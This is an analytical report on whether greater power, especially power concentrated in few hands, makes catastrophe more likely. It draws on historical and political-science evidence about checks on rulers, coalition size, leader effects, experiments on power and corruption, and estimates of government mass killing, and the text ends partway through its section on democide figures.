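# The human record with concentrated power, and whether more power would make catastrophe more likely

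## The argument and its terms

People who worry about advanced technology, and about artificial intelligence (AI) in particular, often think the main danger has passed if the machines do what people want. This report asks whether we should expect things to go well if a technology gave people far more power and they kept control of it. People have gained power over one another many times, through states and armies, and power over nature through science and industry. Historians and political scientists have studied what they did with it, so there is evidence on the question.

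### Power, checks and catastrophe

Power here means the ability to bring about large effects in the world, including effects that other people oppose. The word does not imply harm, since a government needs power to vaccinate a continent as well as to bomb one. Concentrated power is power held by so few people that no one else can reliably stop or remove them. A check is anything that lets others stop, correct or remove a decision-maker. Checks include elections, courts, rival states, a free press, the decision-maker's eventual death, and subordinates who refuse an order.

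Whether power is concentrated depends on the area considered. A dictator may hold concentrated power over his own country but none over neighbouring countries, whose armies can resist him. Nobody has yet held concentrated power over the whole world. In *Extreme power concentration*, 80,000 Hours reports that almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, but that more than two billion live in electoral democracies and no company earns as much as 1 per cent of world output.

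A catastrophe is an event that kills at least 10 million people, or that takes from most people any say over their future with no foreseeable way back. The number is a convention, and a famine that kills nine million is the same kind of event. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) sets a much higher bar for existential risks. They must threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential for good, and he excludes even a new dark age. Both world wars meet the 10-million threshold, and humanity recovered from both. But history contains no example on a world scale of people permanently losing any say over their future, an outcome similar to what Ord calls "a failed world with no way back".

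### Amplification and concentration

People who call power dangerous often conflate two claims. The amplification claim is that more human power, however it is shared, makes existing harms such as war and climate damage larger. The concentration claim is that the same power does more harm when fewer people hold it and there are fewer checks on them.

Amplification and concentration could each increase danger without the other. When many countries burn more coal, oil and gas, climate damage grows through amplification alone, since no person or government controls the total. If a state kept the same nuclear arsenal but let one official order a launch (as the president of the United States can) where two once had to agree, any increase in danger would come from concentration.

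Something close to this comparison occurred in October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis. Ord writes that the Soviet Union sent four submarines towards Cuba, each with a nuclear torpedo about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. While American ships dropped warning charges around one of them, B-59, its captain ordered his crew to ready the torpedo. The political officer, who held the other half of the firing key, agreed. On the other three boats, the consent of the captain and political officer would have been enough. But B-59 happened to carry the commander of the flotilla, Vasili Arkhipov, whose consent was also required, and he refused. All four boats carried the same kind of weapon, but firing it from B-59 required one more person's consent. Ord concedes that the captain might not have fired the torpedo even if Arkhipov had consented.

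The two claims call for different remedies. If only the amplification claim is true, people have to limit power itself, because sharing it more evenly does not help. If only the concentration claim is true, people can have as much power as they like, provided that enough of them share control of it. If both are true, the remedies may conflict, because a body strong enough to stop every country from building a weapon would itself hold a great deal of concentrated power.

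### Acton, Haldane, Russell and Ord

The most famous sentence on the subject, "Power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely," comes from a letter Lord Acton wrote to Mandell Creighton on 5 April 1887. Creighton, an English church historian, had written a history of the papacy, and Acton, a Catholic and a liberal, had reviewed it harshly. In the letter, which survives in the *Acton-Creighton Correspondence*, Acton defended himself and rejected the idea that historians should judge popes and kings "with a favourable presumption that they did no wrong". He argued that any presumption should be against people who hold power and should grow with their power, because the law seldom holds them to account and historians have to make up for that.

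Acton argues there that office corrupts whoever holds it. He also says that great men are "almost always bad men" even when they have only influence and no authority, which suggests that bad people are more likely to rise. Choosing better leaders would help with the second problem but do little about the first. His evidence is a list of names, from Luther to Louis XIV, and one long example, the medieval popes who gave the Inquisition its own tribunal, officials and laws. He does not count cases or look for powerful people who behaved well.

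The historian Herbert Butterfield, in a text available from the online library Eliohs, remarked that Acton's thesis could excuse a ruler as easily as condemn him, because if power corrupts everyone, the corrupted ruler is less to blame. This is a fair objection to using the thesis to judge rulers, but it doesn't weaken the thesis as a prediction of harm, since people under a corrupted ruler suffer the same harm whoever deserves the blame.

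Acton wrote about authority without considering new technology. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane considered it in *Daedalus or Science and the Future* (1924), a paper he had read to a Cambridge society the year before. Near its end he raises the objection that man armed with science "is like a baby with a box of matches". He replies that applied science magnifies injustices until ordinary people can no longer bear them and put a stop to them. Idealists had called for an end to war for centuries and nobody listened, but governments founded the League of Nations after scientists and inventors made war so terrible that they had to act. Haldane allowed that ending war might take "another world-war or two", and that such a war might delay the organisation of the planet by a couple of thousand years, a period he called negligible to a student of geology.

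Haldane accepts amplification but denies that it ends badly. However, the lesson works only if survivors can still change their institutions, and an irreversible catastrophe leaves no one able to do so.

Bertrand Russell (1924) answered him within the year in *Icarus or The Future of Science*. Russell argued that science lets the holders of power carry out their purposes more fully, which is a gain if those purposes are good and a loss if they are evil. He judged the purposes of rulers in his own day to be mainly evil, and concluded that science "does harm by increasing the power of rulers". He also described how science concentrates power. In the old empires, a distant governor decided almost everything, and the sovereign could overrule him only by civil war. The telegraph let the central government send him orders, and the railway let it send troops if he disobeyed.

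Russell concludes that his "only solid hope" is for one group, "say the United States", to dominate the world and slowly turn its rule into an orderly world government. He blames most of the harm on rivalry between nations, and supposes that a victor with no rivals left would feel secure and grow less tyrannical. In his last sentence, though, he wonders whether the collapse of civilisation might be preferable. His suggestion is a real challenge to the concentration claim, because a single ruler of the world would have nobody to fight. But there would also be no foreign power able to stop that ruler, and Russell gives little reason to trust that security makes rulers mild.

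Nearly a century later Ord restated the worry for humanity as a whole. He writes that technology has made people powerful enough to destroy themselves while their wisdom has grown "only falteringly, if at all", and that the risk rises as the gap widens. He thinks people can still choose to close the gap. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, applied much the same thought to AI in *The Adolescence of Technology*, calling it "deeply unclear" whether human institutions are mature enough for the power that is coming.

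### The argument in steps

Put together from these writers, the argument runs as follows.

1. People whom few checks bind have often caused mass harm.
2. The harm grew as their means grew.
3. New technology will enlarge those means or weaken the checks.
4. So, unless people build new checks, catastrophe becomes more likely.

Premise 1 supports the concentration claim and premise 2 the amplification claim. Each of the premises is open to evidence.

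Examples of tyrants are easy to find, so premise 1 is informative only as a comparison between governments with few checks and governments with strong ones. Evidence that governments under strong checks did about as much harm in similar conditions would count against it. So would evidence that most rulers with few checks committed no mass killings, and that the character of the few who did, or the wars they were in, explains the killings better than the lack of checks.

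Premise 2 would be doubtful if deaths from war and massacre, as a share of the people alive at the time, had stayed level or fallen while weapons improved and states grew stronger. It would also be doubtful if the worst killers had mostly used simple tools, because then their aims and their supply of willing helpers would matter more than their equipment. Some weapons may also be so destructive that they deter people from fighting, in which case more power would mean less harm, at least for a time.

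One objection to premise 3 is that some inventions have weakened rulers. 80,000 Hours gives the example of the printing press, which helped shift power from the church towards city merchants, and acknowledges that AI too might end up controlled by many people or make governments easier to monitor. The opposing worry is that aligned AI, meaning AI that tries to do what a given person or group wants, could bring what *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) calls "an unparalleled form of power concentration".

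Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion might not follow. People may build new checks because the harm has grown, as Haldane expected. Or the new power may remove other causes of catastrophe faster than it adds human ones, which is the best case against the whole argument.

### What greater power has done for people

Smallpox killed people for thousands of years, including far more than 10 million in the twentieth century. Vaccination campaigns ended it. The last natural case occurred in 1977, and the World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980. No earlier society could have eradicated it, even with wise and kind rulers.

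The fall in extreme poverty is on a similar scale. The World Bank's *Poverty* page gives the number of extremely poor people as around 2.3 billion in 1990 and 811 million in 2026, while the world's population grew by billions. The UN Statistics Division's *No poverty* has a slightly higher figure for 2026, about 826 million people, or a tenth of humanity, living on less than $3.00 a day after adjustment for prices. But the share of people in extreme poverty has fallen by only three percentage points since 2015. Mahler (2026), in *Extreme Poverty*, finds that progress is the slowest in decades and that over half of the world's poor live in countries where poverty is rising, often because of conflict and weak governance.

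Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, calls this general outlook "rowing" in *Rowing, Steering, Anchoring, Equity, Mutiny*. It holds that science, technology and growth improve the world by helping people do whatever they want to do. His *Summary of history* gives that idea a good deal of support. As far as he can tell, medicine did very little for thousands of years, until anaesthesia and sterile surgery arrived in the mid-nineteenth century, and health is now possibly the main way the world has improved. He cites one estimate that the gain in life expectancy over about a century was worth as much as all the measured growth in world output over the same period.

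This is a serious objection to the conclusion. By the 10-million standard, smallpox was a catastrophe many times over, and people eradicated it by becoming more powerful. The fall in poverty also poses a problem for the concentration claim, because a large part of it took place in China, under a single ruling party.

The objection does not establish that the danger from people themselves has shrunk. The growth of science and industry that made it possible to end smallpox also produced the hydrogen bomb, and someone can accept every figure above and still think a man-made catastrophe more likely than it was in 1900. Karnofsky himself distinguishes empowerment from well-being and allows that one could rise while the other falls. His clearest case of industry making the world worse is factory farming, where the victims are animals and have no say. Gains in health and income build up over decades,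 and people can usually resume them after a setback, but an irreversible catastrophe would end them permanently.

### What a track record can show

To predict what future rulers will do from what past rulers did, people need a base rate, which is the share of comparable cases in which some outcome occurred. Suppose (the figures are invented) that 200 rulers in some period faced few checks and 20 of them ordered mass killings. The base rate is 10 per cent, but judging whether checks matter requires comparing it with the rate among rulers under strong checks. If 30 out of 300 such rulers ordered mass killings, their rate is also 10 per cent and the checks made no visible difference. If only 3 did, their rate is 1 per cent and the difference needs explaining. The lack of checks may still not be the explanation, because war may both remove a country's checks and lead to massacres.

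The rate also depends on which cases count as comparable, a set that statisticians call the reference class. Hitler was a dictator, a wartime leader and a politician who first rose through elections, and those three groups have very different records. Choosing a reference class is harder for a new technology, because even the closest past cases may not resemble it much. Russell warned in 1924 that the effects of industrialism change as it spreads, and that anyone predicting its future from its past has to remember this. Karnofsky thinks more has happened in the last 200 years, about ten generations, than in all the time before, so he sees "pretty serious limits" to what people can learn from history. Human extinction would leave nobody to record it, so its absence from the record is only weak evidence that the risk is low. Ord concludes that people must meet such risks with foresight, because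 they could not learn from a failure and try again.

The argument also has to consider what would have happened otherwise. Acton wrote to Creighton that a critic might say there was so much gunpowder about in 1517 that any spark would have split the church, whatever the popes did. He replied that he could not disprove this and did not wish to: "We must take things as they really occurred." That may be enough for a historian assigning blame, but it is not enough for a forecast, because if the church would have split under any pope, the power of the actual popes made no difference to the outcome.

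A forecaster therefore has to compare each harm with some alternative. The alternative could be a different ruler with the same powers, or the civil war that might have followed if nobody had ruled. Defenders of strong government since Thomas Hobbes have preferred the comparison with civil war because it favors their case. To test the concentration claim, the forecaster has to ask what would have happened in the same country and circumstances if more people had been able to say no to the ruler.

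## What limits a ruler, and how much the ruler's character matters

Rulers depend on other people for almost everything they do. A president cannot collect taxes, guard a border or arrest an opponent alone, so the people who do this work have some power over him. They can remove him, refuse his orders, or tell him that a policy is failing. The fourth check is his own death, which ends his rule even if they do none of these things. Each of these checks has stopped rulers in the past but has also failed at times.

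### Removal

Voters and legislatures regularly remove democratic leaders, usually without violence. A dictatorship has no independent court that could enforce an agreement about when the ruler must leave, so removing him normally takes force or the threat of it. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik studied authoritarian leaders who lost office by nonconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, leaving out natural deaths, elections, votes by ruling bodies and hereditary successions. Of the 303 whose fall he could explain, 205 (68 per cent) lost power to members of their own regime, such as ministers, generals and security chiefs. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise. Assassins killed 20, and foreign powers removed 16.

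A dictator therefore has most to fear from the people he works with. Those insiders do limit his power, but they act for their own purposes. Leonid Brezhnev replaced Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 and Zine El Abidine Ben Ali replaced Tunisia's president in 1987, and both countries remained dictatorships. If a ruler starves a distant province but looks after his generals, the generals have little reason to act. The data also cover only rulers who fell, so they don't show how many plots failed or how many insiders were too frightened to start one.

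A ruler can gain so much power that his allies can no longer threaten to remove him. In Svolik's account, this happens gradually. Suppose a dictator takes a ministry away from an ally. The others suspect that he is breaking their agreement to share power, but they can't be sure, and a failed rebellion would probably get them killed, so they let it pass. The dictator is now a little stronger, and a rebellion over his next move is less likely to succeed. After several such moves he may have nothing left to fear from them. Svolik expects this to be rare, because allies often rebel before it is too late, but to happen in every kind of dictatorship. Stalin, Saddam Hussein and Muammar Gaddafi all reached this position, and none of them lost power to his inner circle. Stalin had a stroke, a foreign army overthrew Saddam, and Gaddafi fell to an uprising. Such personalist regimes also have a distinctive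 record in war.

Committees that meet regularly and follow fixed rules can slow this process, because their members quickly learn when the ruler breaks a rule. Svolik's main example is China after Deng Xiaoping's reforms, when the party's leading bodies began to meet on schedule and follow set procedures. But such rules bind a ruler only as long as enough powerful people will defend them. China's legislature abolished the two-term limit on the presidency in 2018, and Xi Jinping began a third term as party leader in 2022.

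### Refusal

In December 1989, after nearly a decade of severe shortages, riots broke out in the Romanian town of Timișoara. The dictator, Nicolae Ceaușescu, called a rally in Bucharest to condemn them, and the crowd turned on him. He ordered the security forces to disperse the crowd. When protests spread across the country, the army refused to keep using force against the population, and Ceaușescu fell within days. After a summary military trial, soldiers shot him and his wife.

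A single refusal rarely achieves so much. Vasili Arkhipov could stop B-59 from firing its torpedo because the firing procedure required his consent. Xu Qinxian, a Chinese general who had no such veto, refused in May 1989 to lead his troops into Beijing against the protesters in Tiananmen Square. His superiors replaced him, a court martial sent him to prison, and other officers led the army into the city, where soldiers killed hundreds of civilians, possibly more.

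Soldiers who would like to refuse an order have to guess what the others will do. If everyone refuses, no one is left to punish them, but a man who refuses alone may be shot. The psychologist Stanley Milgram found something similar in experiments at Yale in the early 1960s, in which he told volunteers to give another man electric shocks, which were fake. In one version, 26 of 40 volunteers continued to the highest voltage. In another, two actors posing as fellow volunteers refused first, and only 4 of 40 volunteers continued to the end. Some volunteers later said they had suspected the shocks were fake, so the first figure may overstate how readily people obey. The large difference between the two versions still suggests that people are more likely to refuse after someone else has.

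Rulers know this and try to prevent it. They set up rival forces to watch one another, and they pay them well. *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) discusses a problem with paying them, which political scientists call the punisher's dilemma. As the threat to the regime grows, the ruler has to pay his enforcers more, until he can no longer afford the repression he has threatened. He might avoid this expense if AI could do their work.

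### Accurate information

A dictator can command praise, but he cannot find out whether people mean it. The economist Ronald Wintrobe retells an example from Suetonius in *The Dictator's Dilemma* (1998), a chapter of his book on the political economy of dictatorship. The Roman emperor Nero was prouder of his lyre playing than of anything else he did. Greek cities that held musical contests sent him every prize, and Greeks who dined with him begged him to sing. He concluded that only the Greeks really listened to music.

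Wintrobe concluded from this that the more people fear a ruler, the less they tell him, so he knows less about who really supports him and has more reason to be afraid. In a later summary of his work, Wintrobe (2001) made this insecurity the starting point of his account of dictatorship and argued that repression alone is not enough to keep a dictator in office.

Gehlbach and colleagues built a mathematical model to see whether the conclusion follows. In their model, a popular ruler always receives public support. An unpopular ruler receives it only when people are frightened enough to pretend, which is more likely under a more repressive regime. To use invented figures, suppose a ruler has a 40 per cent chance of being popular. Under a mild regime, an unpopular ruler might have a 10 per cent chance of receiving public support. If the ruler receives it, the probability that he is popular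 rises to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1), or about 87 per cent. Under a harsh regime, where an unpopular ruler has a 90 per cent chance of receiving support, the same calculation gives about 43 per cent, so he learns almost nothing from it.

The opposition also sees the public displays of support for the ruler and must judge whether they are genuine. Under a mild regime, the opposition believes they are and doesn't challenge the ruler, so he has no dilemma. Under a very harsh regime, nobody believes them, but the ruler already has a large security force that he can easily use, so he represses whether or not there is a threat. The dilemma is most dangerous to him under moderate repression, when he may gamble that the support is genuine while the opposition gambles that it isn't. Gehlbach and colleagues see Ceaușescu as a ruler who lost such a gamble. They add that a partly competitive election can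 help a ruler, because winning it may persuade his opponents that he is popular even if he cheated a little.

Wintrobe was right that fear distorts the information a ruler receives. The model deals only with popularity, but people who are afraid to criticise a ruler are also afraid to report a failed harvest to him, as local officials were during China's Great Leap famine. A feared ruler is not always insecure, because a strong enough police force can keep him in office while he is badly wrong about the country and nobody corrects him.

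Free speech makes such mistakes easier to expose, though it does not prevent them. The United States and Britain both had a free press and an open opposition in 2003, yet their governments went to war in Iraq over weapons that did not exist. Critics could dispute the evidence before the war, and official inquiries later published what had gone wrong.

### Death and succession

Death is the only check that no ruler has escaped, and it can change policy quickly. Stalin died on 5 March 1953, and by the end of the month his successors had announced an amnesty that freed about 1.2 million prisoners. None of them had dared to propose anything like it while he lived. Mao Zedong died in September 1976, and within a month his successors had arrested the radicals closest to him.

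But death is unpredictable and may come very late. Fidel Castro ruled Cuba for about half a century and then retired. A ruler can also choose an heir who will continue his policies. Hafez al-Assad of Syria groomed his elder son, Basil, and when Basil died in a car accident in 1994, he recalled his younger son, Bashar, an eye doctor training in London. According to Svolik, Hafez spent his last years eliminating Bashar's potential challengers and building a coalition of old comrades, businessmen and party officials to support him. Bashar took office in 2000 and held it until rebels captured Damascus in December 2024, ending more than fifty years of family rule.

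Even a planned succession gives insiders some influence, because an heir needs their support before he has any power. Term limits have the same advantage and don't depend on the ruler dying. They also make a coup less attractive, because rivals know they will soon get another chance at power.

### How many supporters a ruler needs

Most of these checks come from insiders, so the number of insiders a ruler needs should matter. Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2002) worked out the consequences in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*. Their selectorate theory assumes that rulers want above all to stay in office. They tested the theory a year later in a book, *The Logic of Political Survival*.

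The theory uses three quantities. R is the revenue the ruler can spend. W is the size of the winning coalition, the people whose support the ruler needs to stay in office. S is the size of the selectorate, everyone who has some formal say in choosing the ruler and could therefore belong to a winning coalition. In a democracy, the selectorate is the electorate, and the electoral rules determine how much of it a leader needs. In a dictatorship, the winning coalition may be a few dozen generals and officials.

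A ruler can spend his revenue, R, on private goods that only his supporters receive, such as bribes, monopolies and well-paid jobs, or on public goods that benefit everyone, such as honest courts and clean water. If W supporters share the private goods equally, each gets at most R/W. With R at $100 million, a ruler can pay 100 supporters up to $1 million each, but a million supporters only up to $100 each.

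Now suppose that the same $100 million would buy clinics and roads worth $1,000 to every person in the country. If the ruler with 100 supporters built them, a rival could win those supporters over by offering each a million dollars in cash. Split among a million supporters, the money comes to only $100 each, so a rival could beat a cash offer by promising clinics and roads worth ten times as much. The two rulers would therefore have reason to spend the money differently even if they were equally kind. Public goods become the better way to keep office once R/W falls below $1,000, which happens above 100,000 supporters.

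S matters because supporters can defect. A challenger needs some of the ruler's supporters to win, but once in office he can choose his coalition from the whole selectorate, so he can't credibly promise to keep the people who helped him. In the model, a defector's chance of a place in the next coalition is W/S. For members of a military junta, this could be one in two. In some one-party states, where everyone can vote but elections decide very little, it could be one in 10,000, and a supporter would be rash to give up his place.

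A stripped-down version of the model shows how much this loyalty saves the ruler. Supporters who stay receive a payment g every year. Supporters who defect receive the challenger's best offer, R/W, for one year, and after that they have only a W/S chance of receiving g. Let δ be the value to them today of a dollar that they will receive next year. They stay if

g ≥ (R/W) × (1 − δ) / (1 − δ × W/S).

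With δ at 0.9 and R at $100 million, the invented governments in the table come out as follows.

| Government | W | S | W/S | What keeps supporters loyal | Yearly cost | Left for the ruler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military junta | 100 | 200 | 1/2 | about $182,000 each | $18 million | $82 million |
| One-party state with token elections | 100 | 1 million | 1/10,000 | about $100,000 each | $10 million | $90 million |
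| Mass democracy | 1 million | 2 million | 1/2 | public goods worth $1,000 to everyone | $100 million | nothing |

The democratic leader has nothing left over because a supporter who defects can still use the clinics, whoever governs. Since supporters have no private payment to lose, the leader has to match everything the challenger could offer. Real governments provide both private and public goods, but Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect the mix to shift toward public goods as the winning coalition (W) grows.

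Their statistical evidence was weaker than it first appeared. Countries with large winning coalitions are mostly democracies, so a test has to separate the effect of W from the effects of democracy's other features, such as a free press. The book's tests replaced each country's democracy score with the part of the score that W and S could not predict, and so attributed to W any effect it shared with democracy. Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, proved that this gives the same estimate for W as leaving democracy out altogether. When they used the actual scores, 33 of 70 results either lost statistical significance or became significant in the opposite direction. The original method had exaggerated the effect of coalition size in 64 of the 70. For example, the book attributed 13.5 extra years of life expectancy to the largest coalitions, which Clarke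 and Stone judged more than four times too high.

In *Retesting Selectorate Theory* (2008), Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues accepted the criticism of the method but not the conclusion. They ran new tests without that method, controlling for the other elements of democracy, and found a significant effect in the predicted direction for 28 of 31 public goods and private benefits. Another complaint was that the measures were crude, since W could take only five values and S only three. In *A new indicator of coalition size* (2022), Bueno de Mesquita and Smith built a new measure of W from more detailed data.

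Better data may not solve the problem for dictatorships. In *Power Tool or Dull Blade?*, Mary Gallagher and Jonathan Hanson (2015) doubt that anyone can say who belongs to the selectorate or the winning coalition where no formal rules govern succession. Governments without such rules are also the ones that matter most for the claim about concentrated power.

Governments that answer to more people tend to look after more of them, whether the cause is coalition size or some other part of democracy. But the evidence for this concerns schools, health and corruption, and a government can perform badly on all three for decades without killing ten million people.

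### Leaders who died by chance

Selectorate theory predicts the same conduct from any two rulers with the same W and S. But the ruler of the one-party state in the table has $90 million left over, and the theory doesn't predict whether he will spend it on palaces, hospitals or an army. When a ruler has few people to satisfy, more depends on what he wants, which suggests that character should matter most where checks are weakest.

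This is difficult to test because countries often change leaders when things are going badly, and growth might then recover whoever took over. The economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken avoided this problem in *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005) by studying leaders who died in office from illness or accidents, because the timing of such deaths has little to do with the state of the economy. They found 57 such deaths since the Second World War in countries with usable growth data, and compared growth before and after each one. If leaders made no difference, growth should have shifted no more around these deaths than around dates picked at random.

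"Do Leaders Matter?" found that economic growth shifted more than usual after leaders died in office from natural causes or accidents. It estimated that a leader one standard deviation better than another adds about 1.5 percentage points a year to growth, a large effect if it lasts for a decade. The paper detected the effect in autocracies, most strongly in those without parties or legislatures, but not in democracies. In Mozambique, one of its examples, the economy shrank under Samora Machel, who nationalised much of it. After Machel died in a plane crash in 1986, his successor, Joaquim Chissano, turned towards the market and the economy grew again.

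Fifty-seven deaths is a small sample, and growth figures for poor dictatorships are unreliable. Failing to detect an effect in democracies doesn't prove there is none. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if checks limit how far a leader can move a country in either direction. Some of the deaths brought better growth and others worse. Rulers with few checks have a wider range of results, some of them good.

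In *Hit or Miss?* (2009), Jones and Olken used another kind of luck. They collected 298 attempts to assassinate national leaders between 1875 and 2004 and focused on 251 in which the attacker used his weapon. The leader died in 59 of them. Chance often decided the outcome. In November 1939, Hitler left a Munich beer hall earlier than planned, 13 minutes before Georg Elser's bomb exploded there. Countries where an attempt succeeded should therefore resemble countries where one failed, except that the leader died.

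Countries were about 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy after an autocrat was assassinated than after an attempt failed. The killing of a democratic leader brought no such change. Successful assassinations also seemed to make small conflicts worse and may have shortened large ones. Jones and Olken point out that part of the difference in moves to democracy could come from the failed attempts, because an autocrat who survives an attack may become more repressive. A killing may also break up the coalition around a ruler, so its effects may not all be due to the loss of the ruler himself. Even so, the results strongly suggest that rulers are not interchangeable.

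The previous section discussed the character of a few rulers as a rival explanation of mass killing, one that could weaken the case against unchecked power. These studies suggest that character and unchecked power contribute jointly, because a bad leader does less damage where other people can stop him.

### Whether power corrupts

Lord Acton thought powerful people behave badly because office corrupts them and because bad people are more likely to rise to power. Psychologists have mostly tested the first idea.

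Samuel Bendahan and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, had people play games for real money. Some became leaders and decided alone how much they and their followers would receive. A leader could serve the whole group, or could take more for himself in a way that reduced the total. The experimenters varied the number of followers a leader had and the leader's freedom to choose. In the first study, with 478 participants, leaders abused their position more when they had more followers, and also when they had more freedom. The second study followed 240 participants over repeated rounds and measured their honesty and testosterone. Honest people behaved better at first, but honesty did not protect them from the effect of power over time. Leaders with both high power and high testosterone were the most corrupt.

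Katherine DeCelles and colleagues (2012) came to a different view in *Does power corrupt or enable?* They measured participants' moral identity, meaning how important being a moral person was to their sense of self. In the laboratory, students wrote about either a time they had felt powerful or an ordinary day, then decided how much to take from a common pool. Feeling powerful made students with a weak moral identity take more and students with a strong one take less. The researchers found the same pattern in a survey of working adults.

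The experiments contradict each other less than they seem to, because they tested different kinds of power. DeCelles and colleagues made people feel powerful for a few minutes, while Bendahan and colleagues gave people actual control over other people's money for many rounds, which is closer to holding office. But neither experiment gave anyone anything like a ruler's power, and each result comes from a single team.

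Caution is sensible here because some famous findings about power have not held up. In 2010 Dana Carney, Amy Cuddy and Andy Yap reported, from an experiment with 42 participants, that standing in an expansive "power pose" raised testosterone and made people take more risks. Eva Ranehill and colleagues (2015) repeated the experiment with 200 participants and found that people said they felt more powerful, but their hormones and behaviour did not change. Carney later wrote that she no longer believed in the effect.

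The Stanford prison experiment of 1971 influenced how people think about tyranny. Philip Zimbardo randomly assigned students to act as guards or prisoners and stopped the experiment after six days because the guards had become cruel. He concluded that the role had corrupted ordinary people. Thibault Le Texier (2019) showed from the archives that the experimenters had told the guards how to behave and what results they hoped for. When Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam ran a similar study for the BBC without such coaching, the guards were reluctant to use their authority and the prisoners overthrew them.

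The experiments give Acton some support, but they don't show that power corrupts everyone or that a role is enough to make people cruel.

### Malevolent leaders and the arithmetic of selection

David Althaus and Tobias Baumann took up Acton's second idea in their 2020 essay, *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*. They use "malevolent" for people with high levels of psychopathy, narcissism, Machiavellianism and sadism, traits that tend to occur together. Such people are rare, but Althaus and Baumann argue that they want power more than most people do, are better at getting it in violent or lawless conditions because they will lie, betray and kill for it, and do more harm once they have it. Their main examples are Hitler, Stalin and Mao. They worry most about malevolent people who are patient and self-controlled, since impulsive ones more often end up in prison than in power.

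Even a rare trait can become common among rulers if it helps people to gain power. Suppose, for illustration, that 2 per cent of people have some dangerous trait and that they are ten times as likely as others to take power. Then 20 of every 118 rulers, or about 17 per cent, would have the trait. The share would be about 6 per cent if people with the trait were only three times as likely to take power, and about half if they were fifty times as likely.

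Nobody knows the multiple for heads of government. Karen Landay and colleagues (2019) combined studies of psychopathic traits and leadership, mostly in ordinary organisations, and found that people with such traits were only slightly more likely to become leaders. A multiple of ten would be too high for a company but might be too low for a civil war, in which the contenders have to kill their rivals. Several of the worst rulers of the twentieth century came to power during or after a civil war.

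How much this matters also depends on how much more dangerous rulers with the trait are once in office. Suppose 17 per cent of rulers have the trait and are twenty times as likely as others to order a mass killing. They would account for about 80 per cent of the rulers who do so, and keeping them out of office would prevent most of the killing. If they are only twice as likely, they would account for 29 per cent, and most of the rulers who order mass killings would be ordinary ones.

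It is hard to tell which of these is closer to the truth, because historians usually call a ruler psychopathic for what he did in power, and it is then circular to explain what he did by his psychopathy. Evidence from before he took power would be better, but it doesn't always fit what he did later. People who knew Pol Pot as a teacher in Phnom Penh remembered a gentle and charming man, yet he went on to lead one of the deadliest regimes in history relative to its population. He may have hidden his character, or sincere belief in a terrible idea may be enough to lead someone to mass killing.

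Althaus and Baumann propose research into tests of malevolence that people cannot fake, which might one day screen candidates for powerful positions. No such test exists, and whoever ran it would gain power over everyone who wanted office. Dictators who seize power by force would be unlikely to take it. Althaus and Baumann's other proposals, which include stronger democratic institutions, seem more promising because they don't require anyone to recognise a malevolent person in advance.

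### How many people live under weak checks

Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project based at the University of Gothenburg, asks thousands of experts to rate the political institutions of almost every country. From these ratings, *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. About 6 billion people, or 74 per cent of humanity, lived in the autocracies, up from 50 per cent in 2005. Electoral autocracies, whose elections are not free or fair enough to count as democratic, had 46 per cent of the world's people, and closed autocracies had 28 per cent. Only 7 per cent lived in liberal democracies, where courts and legislatures also restrain the government effectively.

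Much of the recent change comes from India's reclassification as an autocracy. According to Our World in Data, which uses the same classification, the number of people with democratic rights fell from 3.9 billion in 2016 to 2.2 billion in 2025, and India accounts for 1.4 billion of that fall. Nord and colleagues also accept that some countries are too close to the line to classify with confidence, so the number of autocracies could be anywhere from 84 to 105.

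Checks are also weakening within democracies. Legislatures lost power to restrain the executive in 21 countries over the past decade and gained it in only four. In the United States, V-Dem's score for this check fell by a third in 2025, to its lowest level in more than 100 years, and V-Dem no longer classifies the country as a liberal democracy. The country's scores for elections remained stable.

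The 74 per cent includes people whose rulers face limits, so it is not the share who live under concentrated power. Many autocrats have to worry about their generals every day, and some still have to worry about voters. Narendra Modi's party lost its parliamentary majority in India's 2024 election and needed the support of smaller parties to stay in government.

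## Mass killing and famine under governments

The political scientist R. J. Rummel spent eight years counting the people governments had killed, to find out whether democracies kill fewer. *20th Century Democide*, the first chapter of his book *Death by Government* (1994), estimates that governments killed almost 170 million people between 1900 and 1987, not counting about 38.5 million battle deaths. If these estimates are even roughly right, governments murdered far more people in those years than died in battle.

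Rummel called this killing democide. The word covers genocide, political massacres, and deaths from forced labour, deliberate famine and the indiscriminate bombing of cities. He adapted Acton's sentence to describe the pattern he found, writing that "Power kills, absolute Power kills absolutely." Fifteen regimes killed at least a million people each. Six of them (the Soviet Union, Communist China, Nazi Germany, Vietnam, Yugoslavia and Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge) together killed about 128 million. Democracies accounted for about 1 per cent of all democide deaths.

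### How far to trust the totals

Rummel collected more than 8,000 estimates from over a thousand sources. For each regime he added up the lowest estimates for every kind of killing, then the highest, and assumed the true total lay between the two sums. He then chose a figure he considered prudent. For Communist China the range was 6 million to about 103 million, and he chose 35 million. He expected his figures to be wrong and offered them only as orders of magnitude.

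Rummel's method probably makes his estimates too high. Estimates cannot fall below zero, but those from hostile or careless sources have no upper limit, so a figure from the middle of the range tends to be too high. Tomislav Dulić (2004) checked Rummel's work on Yugoslavia and concluded that unreliable sources had badly inflated it. Later evidence contradicts the Soviet total even more strongly. Rummel attributed almost 40 million deaths to the Soviet labour camps, but the camps' own records, opened to historians after the Soviet Union fell, show fewer than 2 million. The records leave out some deaths, but no estimate based on them comes close to 40 million. Timothy Snyder (2011) estimated that Stalin's government deliberately killed about 6 million civilians, or 9 million including foreseeable deaths from hunger, deportation and the camps.

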